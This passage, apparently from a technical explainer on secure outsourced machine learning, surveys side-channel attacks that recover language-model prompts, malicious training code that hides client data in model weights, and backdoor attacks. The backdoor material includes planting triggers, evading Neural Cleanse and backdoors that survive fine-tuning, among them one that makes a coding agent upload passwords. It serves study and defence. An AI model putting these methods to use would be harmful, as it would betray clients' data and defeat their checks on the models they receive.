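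Ohrimenko and colleagues built their programs around an instruction called a conditional move, which copies a value from one register to another only if some condition holds. Registers are inside the processor, so nobody outside the chip can see whether the copy happened. An ordinary "if" statement is not safe, because its two branches are different pieces of code and may sit on different pages. The SGX chips of the time also encrypted every write differently, even when the value was the same, so an observer could not tell whether a total had changed. The server chips that clients rent today generally do not, so they can leak whether a value changed.

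The ordinary program stops after the third pass because nothing changed, so the number of passes also depends on the data. The oblivious program runs for a number of passes that the hospitals agree on in advance.

### What a data-oblivious program guarantees

Cryptographers have a standard way to define precisely what it means for the provider to learn nothing from the access pattern. The trace is the sequence of memory, disk and network accesses that the adversary can observe while the program runs. The public parameters, Z, are the facts that the clients are willing to reveal. For k-means, these are the numbers of points, values per point, clients, clusters and passes. The rest of the input, X, is secret.

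The definition then asks for a simulator, a program that receives Z but never X and tries to produce a convincing fake trace. Imagine a game in three steps:

1. The adversary chooses the secret data X, consistent with the public parameters.
2. A referee flips a coin. On heads, the referee runs the real program on X and shows the adversary the trace. On tails, the referee runs the simulator on Z and shows its fake trace instead.
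3. The adversary guesses how the coin landed.

The program is data-oblivious if there is a simulator such that every adversary with realistic computing power satisfies

Pr[the guess is right] ≤ 1/2 + negl(λ)

Here λ is the length of the secret keys, and negl(λ) is a negligible amount, which shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ. An adversary can always win half the time by guessing. If it can hardly do better, anyone could have produced the trace without the data, so the trace reveals nothing about the data beyond Z.

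With the six patients, the simulator for the oblivious version writes "low, high" six times per pass. This matches the real trace, so the adversary wins with probability 1/2. For the ordinary version, the adversary can give each patient a reading of 1 or 4 at random, so all 64 patterns are equally likely in the first pass. A simulator that hasn't seen the readings produces the right pattern only one time in 64. The adversary answers "real" if the pattern matches the readings and "simulated" otherwise. It is always right when the trace is real and right 63 times out of 64 when the trace is simulated, so it wins with probability 127/128.

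The k-means program doesn't need the negligible term, but other programs do. Some of them hide their accesses by shuffling encrypted records into a secret random order, and an adversary could in principle guess the key.

The guarantee depends heavily on what counts as public, because the definition permits anything in Z to leak. If hospital C's number of patients is sensitive, the program has to pad C's data with dummy records up to an agreed size. The definition covers only the trace, so the guarantee doesn't extend to leaks through timing, power or the contents of the finished model. The proof applies to the instructions that the processor actually runs. A compiler that turns a conditional move back into a branch, perhaps for speed, would break the guarantee even if the source code stayed the same, so Ohrimenko and colleagues wrote their basic operations in assembly language.

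### What it cost in 2016

Ohrimenko and colleagues tested five algorithms on an Intel processor with SGX. The table gives each running time as a multiple of the time for the same job without an enclave or encryption.

| Algorithm | Data | Enclave and encryption | With data-oblivious code as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | MNIST, images of handwritten digits | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | SUSY, 2.25 million simulated particle collisions with 18 values each | 1.07 | 1.08 |
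| k-means | MNIST, 70,000 images of 784 pixels, in 10 clusters | 1.91 | 2.99 |
| Decision trees | Nursery, about 6,400 school applications with 27 values each | 1.22 | 31.1 |
| Matrix factorization | MovieLens, 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users | 1.07 | 115 |

The slowdown depends mainly on how selectively the ordinary algorithm uses memory. A neural network and a support vector machine (a method that separates two classes with a boundary) do nearly the same arithmetic for every example, so there was little to hide. In k-means, the oblivious code updates all ten clusters for each point instead of one, but this made the protected job only about 1.6 times slower because the ordinary program already compares each point with all ten centres.

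A decision tree applies a series of tests, following a single path from the top to an answer. The oblivious version must also look through many other nodes to hide that path. Matrix factorization predicts how people will rate films by learning a short profile for each user and each film. For every rating, the ordinary program fetches one user's profile and one film's profile, which reveals who rated what. The oblivious version brings ratings and profiles together by repeatedly sorting the whole collection with a fixed sequence of comparisons. This sorting causes most of the 115-fold slowdown.

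The main alternative at the time was secure multi-party computation, in which the hospitals would compute the result together on encrypted or divided data, without having to trust any chip. A 2015 system called GraphSC took 13 hours to factorize a matrix of one million ratings, and another group's earlier attempt had needed three hours for 16,000. Ohrimenko and colleagues reported that their system's overheads were several orders of magnitude lower than those of cryptographic methods. Unlike their system, however, these methods would still protect the hospitals if the provider opened the chip.

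### Where a neural network still leaks

*Privado* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) found that a neural network can leak information without oblivious code, although the slowdown of 3 percent could suggest that the hospitals can skip it. Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, which uses every weight in the same order for any input. Between the multiplications, however, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. The Torch library, which many researchers used at the time, wrote to memory only when a number needed replacing, so an adversary watching the memory addresses could tell which of the network's neurons were active.

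The attacker runs its own labelled images through the same network, records the accesses at the ReLU steps, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the accesses. It then applies the classifier to the accesses recorded for the victim's encrypted image. This attack guessed the right label for 97 percent of handwritten digits and 71 percent of images in CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The networks were right 99 and 79 percent of the time, so the attacker did almost as well. In the hospitals' case, the provider would learn most diagnoses without seeing the X-rays.

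Grover and colleagues found that the branches in neural network code almost always follow one pattern, either assigning a value to a variable or doing nothing, which let them replace the branches automatically with conditional moves. Their system, Privado, runs networks without input-dependent accesses, with an average overhead of 17.18 percent across eleven models. They excluded timing and did not try to hide the network's structure.

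### Which parts of a language model depend on the text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its matrix multiplications are as regular as an image classifier's. The leaks come from the steps around the multiplications and from shortcuts that skip some of the multiplications.

The first such step is tokenization, which turns the text into token numbers. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, splits each word into characters and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces, looking up each possible merge in a table. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) traces this process for the fragment "BPE" with a space in front. The program looks up the four characters, then the pairs space-B, B-P and P-E. In the next pass, it looks up pairs that contain the merged piece "space-B", so an observer can tell which pair was merged. The program randomizes the table's layout when it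 starts, but the layout then stays fixed. An attacker can therefore send a few prompts of its own to map which address holds which entry, and then work out the text from the addresses the program accesses.

Lee and colleagues report that an attack called TDXRay reconstructed prompts from an unmodified virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX, with more than 90 percent similarity to the originals across several families of models. The attack combined page blocking with a cache side channel, which narrowed each access to 64 bytes. TDX takes direct control of the page tables for private memory away from the host, but the host can still ask the trusted module to block a page and then learn when the virtual machine tries to access it. The basic weakness that Xu and colleagues exploited in 2015 therefore still exists on current hardware.

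Next, the model looks up each token of the prompt in its embedding table, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. If a row holds 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, it fills two pages, so a page fault is enough to identify the token. During training, the program also updates the same rows, so the provider can observe every token in the data a second time. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, mention an existing attack on embedding lookups and assume that the client has already blocked it, so that they can test a different leak.

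That leak is a later form of the one in Privado. In some language models, only a small share of the neurons is active for any given token, and fast serving software skips the weights of the inactive ones, which leaves gaps in the memory access pattern. Jo and colleagues attacked one such program, PowerInfer, running on ordinary processors inside a TDX virtual machine. The host first watches the virtual machine load the model from disk, which shows where each neuron's weights are stored in memory. It then blocks access to a few chosen pages and records which of them the program requests for each token.

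To turn this record into text, the attacker uses its own copy of the model. At each position, it runs the model on the tokens recovered so far to rank the likely next tokens, then tries them in order until one produces the observed pattern of active neurons. By watching only 100 neurons in the first layer, the attack recovered both prompts and answers with scores above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. The attack slowed the service by 3.7 to 7.2 percent and needed no physical access.

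The attacker needs the model's weights, which is realistic when the client runs a public model. Jo and colleagues found that the attack still worked when the client had adapted a public model with a small private add-on, if the attacker watched 400 neurons instead of 100. The attack would not work directly against a developer whose model is secret.

Mixture-of-experts models skip far more. Each model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, asked how much an observer could learn from the router's choices alone. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model whose router picks 4 of 32 experts at each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts out of 32, so each layer could reveal up to about 15 bits, and all the layers together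 up to 363 bits per token. The choices are uneven, which lowered the estimate to at most 206 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits, so the choices could easily hold enough information to identify each token, although much of that information repeats from layer to layer.

A decoder trained on the expert choices for 100 million tokens of web text recovered 91.2 percent of tokens exactly on new text. A simpler decoder that looked at each token separately recovered 63.1 percent, so using the surrounding tokens accounted for much of the accuracy. Replacing some of the choices with random ones lowered the accuracy, but not to zero. These results are for passages of only 32 tokens and assume the attacker already has the choices for all 24 layers.

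If the experts sit on different machines, the provider can tell which were chosen by seeing which machines become busy. Nuriyev and Kulp also cite MoEcho, an earlier attack that inferred the choices from a graphics processor's performance counters. *GATEBLEED* (2025) describes an attack that uses the power-saving features of the matrix unit inside some Intel processors. The attack identified the chosen expert with 100 percent accuracy, but only in a small test model with two experts, one much deeper than the other. Large models usually have many experts of the same size, which should be harder to tell apart.

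A hostile client can also get at another client's text without watching memory. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) exploits a mixture-of-experts variant in which each expert picks the tokens to process from a whole batch. If the provider puts two clients' requests in the same batch, one client's tokens can affect how the other's are processed, and the model's answers then reveal private data. An enclave does not help, because the leak is part of the computation that the clients agreed to run. Preventing different clients' data from affecting one another within a batch does help.

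A confidential GPU keeps its working memory in the same package as the processor, so Lee and colleagues treat that memory as part of the trusted hardware. If the embedding lookup and all the experts are on one such GPU, the host cannot see which addresses they access. The tokenizer normally runs on the CPU, so its memory accesses remain exposed even when the rest of the model is on a protected GPU. Moving it to the GPU would hide them, but Lee and colleagues measured a slowdown of more than 600 times, because tokenization involves many branches, which GPUs handle badly.

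OTRO instead hides the accesses with oblivious RAM, which makes any two sequences of lookups of the same length look alike. In the older "square-root" form, the program stores the table in a secret random order and keeps a small stash of recently used entries, which it scans in full on every lookup. If the entry is already in the stash, the program fetches an unused dummy from the table, so an observer always sees one fresh location. When the stash fills up, the program must reshuffle the whole table, which is slow. Tokenizer tables never change, so OTRO keeps several shuffled copies and reshuffles one while the others answer lookups. It also begins computing on the first part of the prompt while it is still tokenizing the rest.

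When Lee and colleagues tried a standard oblivious RAM, which arranges the table as a tree, the tokenizer became about 19 times slower and the average wait for the first word of the answer tripled. OTRO matched the unprotected waiting time for prompts of realistic size on three of the four models tested. It still reveals the prompt's length, which is a public parameter in the formal definition. Prompt length can itself be sensitive, especially when an observer can combine it with network packet sizes.

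These attacks target particular steps, and nobody has checked a complete language model service against the 2016 definition. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers have not systematically studied leakage inside enclaves from attention patterns, from the stored results that a model reuses for each new token, or from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. Modern services use many such shortcuts for speed. Any shortcut that does less work for some inputs than for others could in principle reveal something about the input, unless it runs where the provider cannot watch.

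### When the provider writes the training code

So far the hospitals have chosen their own program. Many clients have data but no machine learning staff, so they use the provider's program. If that program is malicious, an enclave offers little protection because the program has full access to the data. The 2016 threat model excluded this case.

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) shows how such a program can leak data even without a network connection. The provider supplies the code and cannot observe the training, but later gets the finished model or can query it. The code hides part of the training data in the model, which remains about as accurate as one trained normally, so the client cannot detect the leak by testing its accuracy.

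The simplest method hides data in the last digits of the model's weights. Computers commonly store each weight in 32 bits, and the lowest ones barely affect the model's answers. The malicious code trains the model normally and then overwrites those bits with patient data. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 10 million weights can carry 20 megabytes, enough for about 400 uncompressed X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels at one byte per pixel.

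The client could destroy this message by rounding the weights. A second method is harder to remove because it shapes the weights during training. Let s be a list of secret values, one for each weight, and let θ be the weights. The code minimizes

ℓ(θ) − λ_c |corr(θ, s)|

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, corr is the correlation between the weights and the secret values, and λ_c sets how strongly the code pushes the two together. The extra term resembles regularization, a standard technique that adds a penalty to the loss to keep a model from fitting its examples too closely. Someone who reads the code quickly might not see anything wrong with it. A related method stores one secret bit in the sign of each weight.

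The third method works even if the provider never obtains the weights and can only query the model. The malicious code adds artificial examples to the training data, with labels that encode the secret. The provider can generate the same artificial inputs, so it later submits them to the model and decodes the secret from the answers. With only two possible answers, "pneumonia" or "clear", each query yields at most one bit. An uncompressed X-ray would take about 400,000 queries, but a 100-byte patient record would take only 800.

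A client could defend its data by reading the training code, but the provider may regard that code as a trade secret. Chiron, a system that Hunt, Song and colleagues described in 2018, protects the data while letting the provider keep the code secret. The provider's code runs inside an SGX enclave, within a sandbox, a software layer that controls everything the code can send out. The sandbox comes from an earlier system, Ryoan, which Duy and colleagues describe as a way to stop untrusted data-processing modules from leaking information. The client uses attestation to check the sandbox, whose code can be public, and does not need to see the provider's code.

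Chiron also hides the finished model from both sides. The client can query it but cannot see its structure, and the provider doesn't receive the weights. The provider therefore cannot recover data hidden in the weights, at least as long as the client controls who may query the model. If the hospitals later opened the model to the public, the provider could pose as an ordinary user and try the third method. Hunt and colleagues trained standard image classifiers with Chiron and judged its speed and accuracy practical for common uses.

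### What this means for managed fine-tuning

In managed fine-tuning, a client uploads examples and the provider uses its own code to adapt one of its models to them. The provider then usually hosts the adapted model and answers the client's requests with it. In an ordinary service, the provider can read the uploaded examples directly, so it would gain nothing from Song and colleagues' attack, which smuggles data out through the weights. The attack starts to matter when a provider moves the service into enclaves and promises that it cannot see the client's data.

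Fine-tuning leaves plenty of room for the attack. Providers often keep the original model unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each client. An adapter with 10 million weights and 16 spare bits in each could hold about 20 million characters of plain text, enough for 10,000 training examples of 2,000 characters, which may be the client's entire data set. A valid attestation report would not rule this out if the client cannot inspect the code that the report identifies.

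The client could ask for the code and the right to build it, but the provider may refuse to reveal its training methods, and most clients could not recognize a malicious loss term anyway. The client could instead ask to keep the adapter and have the provider delete its copy, but running the adapter usually requires the provider's secret base model, so the adapter would have to go back into an enclave each time. Chiron's arrangement seems the best fit, with the training code in a sandbox and the adapter encrypted under a key that only attested enclaves and the client can use. The client would also need to limit who can query the trained model.

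Even then, malicious code can use page faults to get around the sandbox. The provider's program could read one page whenever the next secret bit is 0 and another whenever it is 1. The provider's operating system could then read the bits from the faults, even though the program had sent no message and written no file. Careful programming protects the hospitals' own k-means job, but it doesn't help when the programmer is trying to leak the data. The sandbox would have to restrict the provider's code to a list of operations that are already data-oblivious, such as matrix multiplication and the branch-free version of ReLU. The 2016 results suggest that this would add little overhead for a plain neural network, but a service using sparse or mixture-of-experts shortcuts would need to run them inside a GPU whose memory accesses the host cannot see.

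## Altering the training

The code in Song and colleagues' attack leaks the client's data but still returns roughly the model the client ordered. A provider that controls the training can also return a different model. The hospitals might receive one that fails on command, one that is slightly worse than it should be, or one whose training cost far less than the training they paid for.

### Why a provider would return a different model

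A provider's most ordinary reason for altering the training is to save money. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a client who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and receives a model trained for one pass over 50,000. The provider bills for processing 300,000 examples but processes only 50,000, a sixth of the work. It could also start from a weaker model than the contract names, or switch to a smaller one partway through.

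A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Jin and colleagues give the example of a malicious employee who adds backdoor examples to the training set and removes them after training. The company gains nothing from this and may never find out.

A provider could also make the model worse or more biased for everyone, without using a trigger. Jin and colleagues name embedded biases as a risk but do not develop an example. A provider that sells a rival diagnostic model might want the hospitals' model to miss a few extra pneumonias, or to do worse on hospital C's patients.

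Testing can, in principle, reveal a general weakness. Suppose the hospitals hold back 1,000 X-rays and the model's true accuracy is 92 percent. Chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 0.9 points (√(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) ≈ 0.009), so a one-point loss would be hard to detect. With 10,000 X-rays, chance moves it by only about 0.3 points. But the hospitals would also have to know what accuracy an honest run would have reached, and they outsourced the training because they could not do it themselves. The same problem makes it hard to catch a provider that skips work. A backdoor is even harder to find because it doesn't change the average accuracy.

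### Control over the procedure as well as the data

Most research on backdoors assumes an attacker who can only tamper with the training data, such as by planting doctored images where the client will collect them. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) calls this a dataset-level adversary. The client still runs the training honestly and has the doctored images on its own disk. A training-level adversary can change the training procedure itself, as can a provider that runs the job.

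The training-level adversary can use as many doctored examples as it likes, because nobody else sees them. It can change the loss, the learning rate (the step size η) or the number of steps. Some attacks need this control, including the Wasserstein backdoor, which uses access to the victim model's internals during training to train a second network that designs the triggers. The adversary can also write some of the weights by hand.

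The client never sees the data the provider actually trained on, so it cannot use defences that search the training data for doctored examples. Two well-known ones, Spectral Signature and Activation Clustering, examine the model's internal representation of each training example and flag examples that form an unusual group. If the hospitals ran either tool on their own clean files, it would have no doctored images to flag.

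| Defence | What it needs | Against a provider that runs the training |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for suspicious training examples | The data actually used | Fails, because the provider can show the client clean data |
| Training methods with proven resistance to doctored data | A trainer who follows the method | Fails, because the provider can run something else |
| Searching the finished model for a trigger | The model and a few correctly labelled examples | Usable, but a provider can evade it |
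| Removing any backdoor blindly, for example by pruning neurons | The model, and often some knowledge of the attack | Usable, but often makes the model less accurate |

Running the hospitals' own attested program in an enclave removes most of the provider's control over training. The training-level adversary therefore matters mainly for jobs that run outside enclaves or use code the provider wrote.

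### One backdoored run, step by step

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack in the setting of outsourced training. In its threat model, the client sends the trainer its data and the layout of the network, and gets back the weights. The client accepts the model if the model's accuracy on a private set of held-back examples reaches a target. The trainer cannot see these examples. It also cannot change the layout, so it cannot add a trigger detector to the network.

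Applied to the hospitals, with 60,000 X-rays, the attack runs as follows.

1. The hospitals upload the images, the diagnoses and the network's layout, and say that they will accept any model that is at least 92 percent accurate.
2. The provider chooses a trigger, such as a small bright square in a corner that is always dark in real X-rays, and a target answer, "clear".
3. It copies 6,000 X-rays that show pneumonia, adds the square to each copy and changes the label to "clear". In Gu and colleagues' digit experiment, a 10 percent share of doctored images was enough.
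4. It trains on all 66,000 images. With t for the square, the training minimizes

   Σ ℓ(y, f_θ(x)) + Σ ℓ("clear", f_θ(x + t))

The provider's training loss has two sums, one over the hospitals' real X-rays and one over doctored copies that contain a square. The two hardly conflict, because no real image contains the square. If training doesn't converge, the provider adjusts the learning rate or the batch size. It then deletes the doctored copies and returns the weights, along with whatever training log the hospitals expect. The hospitals test the model on their held-back X-rays, and it passes because none of them contains the square. Months later, anyone who knows about the square can add it to a patient's image and get the answer "clear".

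Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, training a network to read each digit as the next one up whenever the trigger was present. The network misread 0.48 percent of ordinary digits, slightly fewer than the 0.50 percent for an honestly trained network. On images with the trigger, it gave the attacker's answer 99.44 percent of the time. Some filters in its first layer had learned to detect the trigger, doing the job of the detector that the trainer was not allowed to add.

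They then used 8,612 images of American traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The networks classified more than 90 percent of stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs, while their average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for the honestly trained network. When the researchers put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

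When the sticker was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent, a drop that is not visible in the averages. A client who checked each kind of sign separately would have had reason to ask questions, but only if they knew what an honestly trained network would score, and few clients do.

### Clean data in a harmful order

The provider can do damage without altering any training examples, by changing their order. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, pointed out that ordinary training assumes random batches but that developers rarely check this. The operating system, the disk or the storage software can each change the order, and the provider controls all of them.

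The order matters because each step starts from where the previous one ended. Take two batches with gradients g₁ and g₂ at the starting weights θ₁, and let H₁ and H₂ be the second derivatives of their losses. After both steps, the weights are approximately

θ₃ ≈ θ₁ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η² H₂g₁

Swapping the batches changes the last term to η² H₁g₂. The difference is tiny for two batches, but a training run has many thousands, and an attacker can choose an order in which these terms shift the weights in a harmful direction.

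The attacker trains a small model alongside the client's, uses it to estimate how difficult each example is, and sorts the examples, for instance from easiest to hardest. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, an honest run reached 90.5 percent accuracy. Changing only the order of the batches lowered this to between 78 and 80 percent. When the attacker also moved images between batches, accuracy peaked at about 31 percent during the first pass, while the attacker was still collecting the data, and was mostly near chance after that.

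The attack has limits. Reordering whole batches barely affected a model that classified news articles, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than two points when the batches were drawn afresh for every pass. A model that lost 12 points would also fail most acceptance tests, so a provider that wants to go unnoticed would probably prefer to interfere briefly. In one experiment, Shumailov and colleagues disrupted only the tenth pass, and the model was still about 3 percent worse at the hundredth, a difference a client could easily attribute to chance.

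They also planted backdoors using only clean images. The attacker works out which gradient a batch of triggered images would produce, then searches the real data for a batch with a similar gradient:

minimize ‖∇ℓ(triggered images) − ∇ℓ(real images)‖

The model learns the trigger without training on any image that contains it. With a trigger covering 30 percent of the picture, the backdoor worked on 91 percent of images (± 13) when the attacker could inspect the model, and on 68 percent (± 19) when it could not. Training on ordinary doctored data achieved 99 percent, and random guessing would achieve about 10 percent. A second trigger, made of white lines, worked on no more than about 34 percent of images. The method also repeats some images and leaves others out, so it does more than reorder the data.

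A reordered run can pass a final check like VC3's, because it still processes every portion of the input exactly once. Encryption helps, because the attacker has to read the images to sort them by difficulty. The hospitals would be safer still if their program chose the order inside the enclave, using random numbers that the provider cannot influence.

### Evading a search for triggers

Neural Cleanse, a widely used detection tool, needs only the finished model and a few correctly labelled examples, so the hospitals could run it themselves. For each possible answer c, it searches for the smallest change that turns any image into one that the model labels c. In an honest model, these changes tend to be of similar size. If a small square in the corner is enough for one answer, that answer stands out. With s_c for the size of the change, the tool computes an anomaly index:

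index_c = |s_c − median(s)| / MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how far the sizes typically lie from their median. The tool flags any answer with an index above 2 as suspicious.

This rule needs several answers to compare, but the hospitals' model has only two, "pneumonia" and "clear". Two numbers are always equally far from their median, so their index can never be above 1, and the tool would never flag the model, whatever the provider had done to it.

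Jia and colleagues showed that a training-level adversary can also evade the tool on models with more answers. The provider uses a smaller step size for the doctored images than for the clean ones:

θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(clean images) − η_b ∇ℓ(doctored images)

This weakens the backdoor, so the target answer stands out less. When η_b was a hundredth of η, Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models, even though their triggers were of the BadNets type it was originally designed to catch. Jia and colleagues trained only ten models at each setting, all on CIFAR-10, so the exact proportion is uncertain. An attacker who could only tamper with the data would not have this option, because the client would set the step size.

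Their own defence sends parts of the training to several providers and compares the results, which avoids having to guess what a backdoor looks like.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Neural Cleanse fails because it makes assumptions about triggers that a better tool might not make. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether any tool could always succeed. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a loan-approval model. The provider later sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells applicants how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves them.

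They define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One trains a model h, which answers either −1 or 1, and returns it with a secret key. The other uses the key to change any input x into a nearby input x′ such that h(x′) = −h(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The definition of a data-oblivious program uses the same kind of guessing game.

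The game's difficulty depends on what the examiner can see. A black-box examiner can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. A white-box examiner also has the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that a white-box examiner can check everything a black-box examiner can.

**A backdoor hidden from queries.** Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple checksum, which is easy to adapt to the hospitals' X-rays. The provider divides the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 X-ray into 128 groups of 392 and chooses a secret list of 128 bits. It adds a small circuit to the network that checks whether the sum of the pixel values in each group is odd or even. If all 128 results match the secret list, the circuit overrides the model's answer. An ordinary X-ray matches with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so testing will almost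 certainly never trigger the backdoor by accident. The provider can make any X-ray match by changing at most one pixel per group by a single brightness step, plus one more pixel to select the answer it wants.

The checksum's secret list is stored in the network, so anyone with the weights could copy it and use the backdoor. The full construction replaces the checksum with a digital signature, in which one key signs messages and a different, public key checks the signatures. The network contains only the public key. It treats part of the input as a message and part as a signature, and overrides the answer if the signature is valid. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one without the signing key.

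This works for any model. It assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography. Someone who reads the weights may be able to find the added circuit, but could not find any input that triggers it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers and reports considerable overhead. The attack suits a hosted service, where the client never receives the weights. It would be a poor choice against the hospitals if they had specified the layout and checked for extra parts.

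**A backdoor hidden from inspection.** The other construction has no added circuit. It applies to a simple kind of network called Random Fourier Features, which has one hidden layer of cosines:

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) )

An honest trainer draws the vectors g_i at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the w_i. The malicious trainer draws the g_i so that each has an inner product with a secret vector s very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts the argument of every cosine by almost exactly half a turn. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term changes sign and the answer flips.

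No efficient test can distinguish the altered vectors from random ones, provided that certain lattice problems are hard. These problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, and much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on them. A similar construction for one-layer ReLU networks relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data.

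The provider alters only the random numbers. Even with proof that it had run exactly the agreed program on their data, the hospitals could still receive a model with the backdoor. To rule that out, they would have to supply the randomness themselves or check where it came from.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the cosine network, someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better than the backdoor's. The same method should also work on honest models, since otherwise it could be used to tell them from backdoored ones. The backdoor therefore seems to give its owner little that an outsider could not get anyway, even though it is undetectable.

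One backdoor construction gives the provider a secret vector z such that x and x + z produce almost the same internal result, however different they look. The provider could use it to make an altered X-ray look unchanged to the model. If the first layer compresses n inputs to m numbers, the provider's advantage over everyone else grows roughly as 2^(n/m). The clean and backdoored models differ statistically by only about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so even unlimited computing power would not help an examiner much. The difference is small but not negligible, at about 0.1 if the layer compresses its input a hundredfold. The construction also requires that the first layer be random and frozen, and that the remaining layers not stretch or shrink distances too much.

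Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, came closer to the models that people use. They add a sparse signal to the weights of a trained image classifier's last layers and cover it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 93.5 to 99.6 percent of images. Neural Cleanse and two newer tools did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12, where guessing scores 0. The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model that has the same kind of noise added, so it does not address how suspicious the noise itself might look. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points, which a client with a good benchmark might notice.

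| Construction | Kind of model | Hidden from | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature | Any | Queries | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer | Inspection of weights and data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep, with a frozen random first layer | Inspection, even with unlimited computing power, up to a small error | None for hiding; lattice problems for the owner's advantage |
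| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Inspection, relative to a noisy clean model | Sparse PCA is hard |

Researchers have also designed a version for general networks and language models, using indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that makes a program's inner workings unreadable. Bogdanov and colleagues judge it far from practical.

With the signature construction, a client who can only test the finished model will not find the backdoor by running more tests. A certificate that the model resists small changes to its input would also be worthless, because every input has a nearby one that flips the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor.

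One defence does not require detecting the backdoor. The client runs the model on several copies of each input with random noise added and averages the answers, so a tiny change to the input can't flip the result. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. A provider who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change. Adding more noise also makes the model less accurate.

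### Backdoors that survive later training

A backdoor can survive further training on clean data, so a client who cannot find one cannot rely on retraining to remove it. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish ones. The retrained network was 74.9 percent accurate on ordinary signs, better than the 72.7 percent of an honestly trained network, but only 61.6 percent accurate on signs with the sticker.

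Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger result that any network can be converted into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent never changes, whatever the loss. A client who tried to train such a network on a new task would notice that it learned nothing, so a careful provider would probably protect only the hidden circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues say that most natural versions of their signature backdoor survive gradient descent even without this protection.

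Whether a backdoor in a language model survives further training depends heavily on the backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one triggered by the length of the input, which makes a model reveal its operator's confidential instructions. After the model was trained further to sort news articles, an unrelated task, the attack still worked about 40 percent of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55 percent, against 91.68 percent for one that had started clean. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports experiments in which backdoors with long triggers survived several rounds of safety training, while those with short triggers nearly vanished after the first. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that further training can also leave a backdoor partly working or reroute it.

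An attacker can prepare for the client's later training. Let L_b be the loss on triggered examples, which is low when the backdoor works well, and let g be the gradient of one of the client's clean training steps. After that step,

L_b(θ − ηg) ≈ L_b(θ) − η⟨∇L_b(θ), g⟩

If the backdoor's gradient points in a similar direction to the client's, the client's training strengthens the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that uses trigger words chosen to align the two gradients.

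Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, applied the idea to models that fix software bugs. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the backdoor made the model upload a file of passwords to the attacker. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first on examples of good work and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards solving tasks. The table gives the share of triggered cases in which the attack worked.

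| Model size | Backdoor | At release | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Ordinary | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion parameters | Prepared to persist | – | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | Ordinary | 100% | 20% | 20% |
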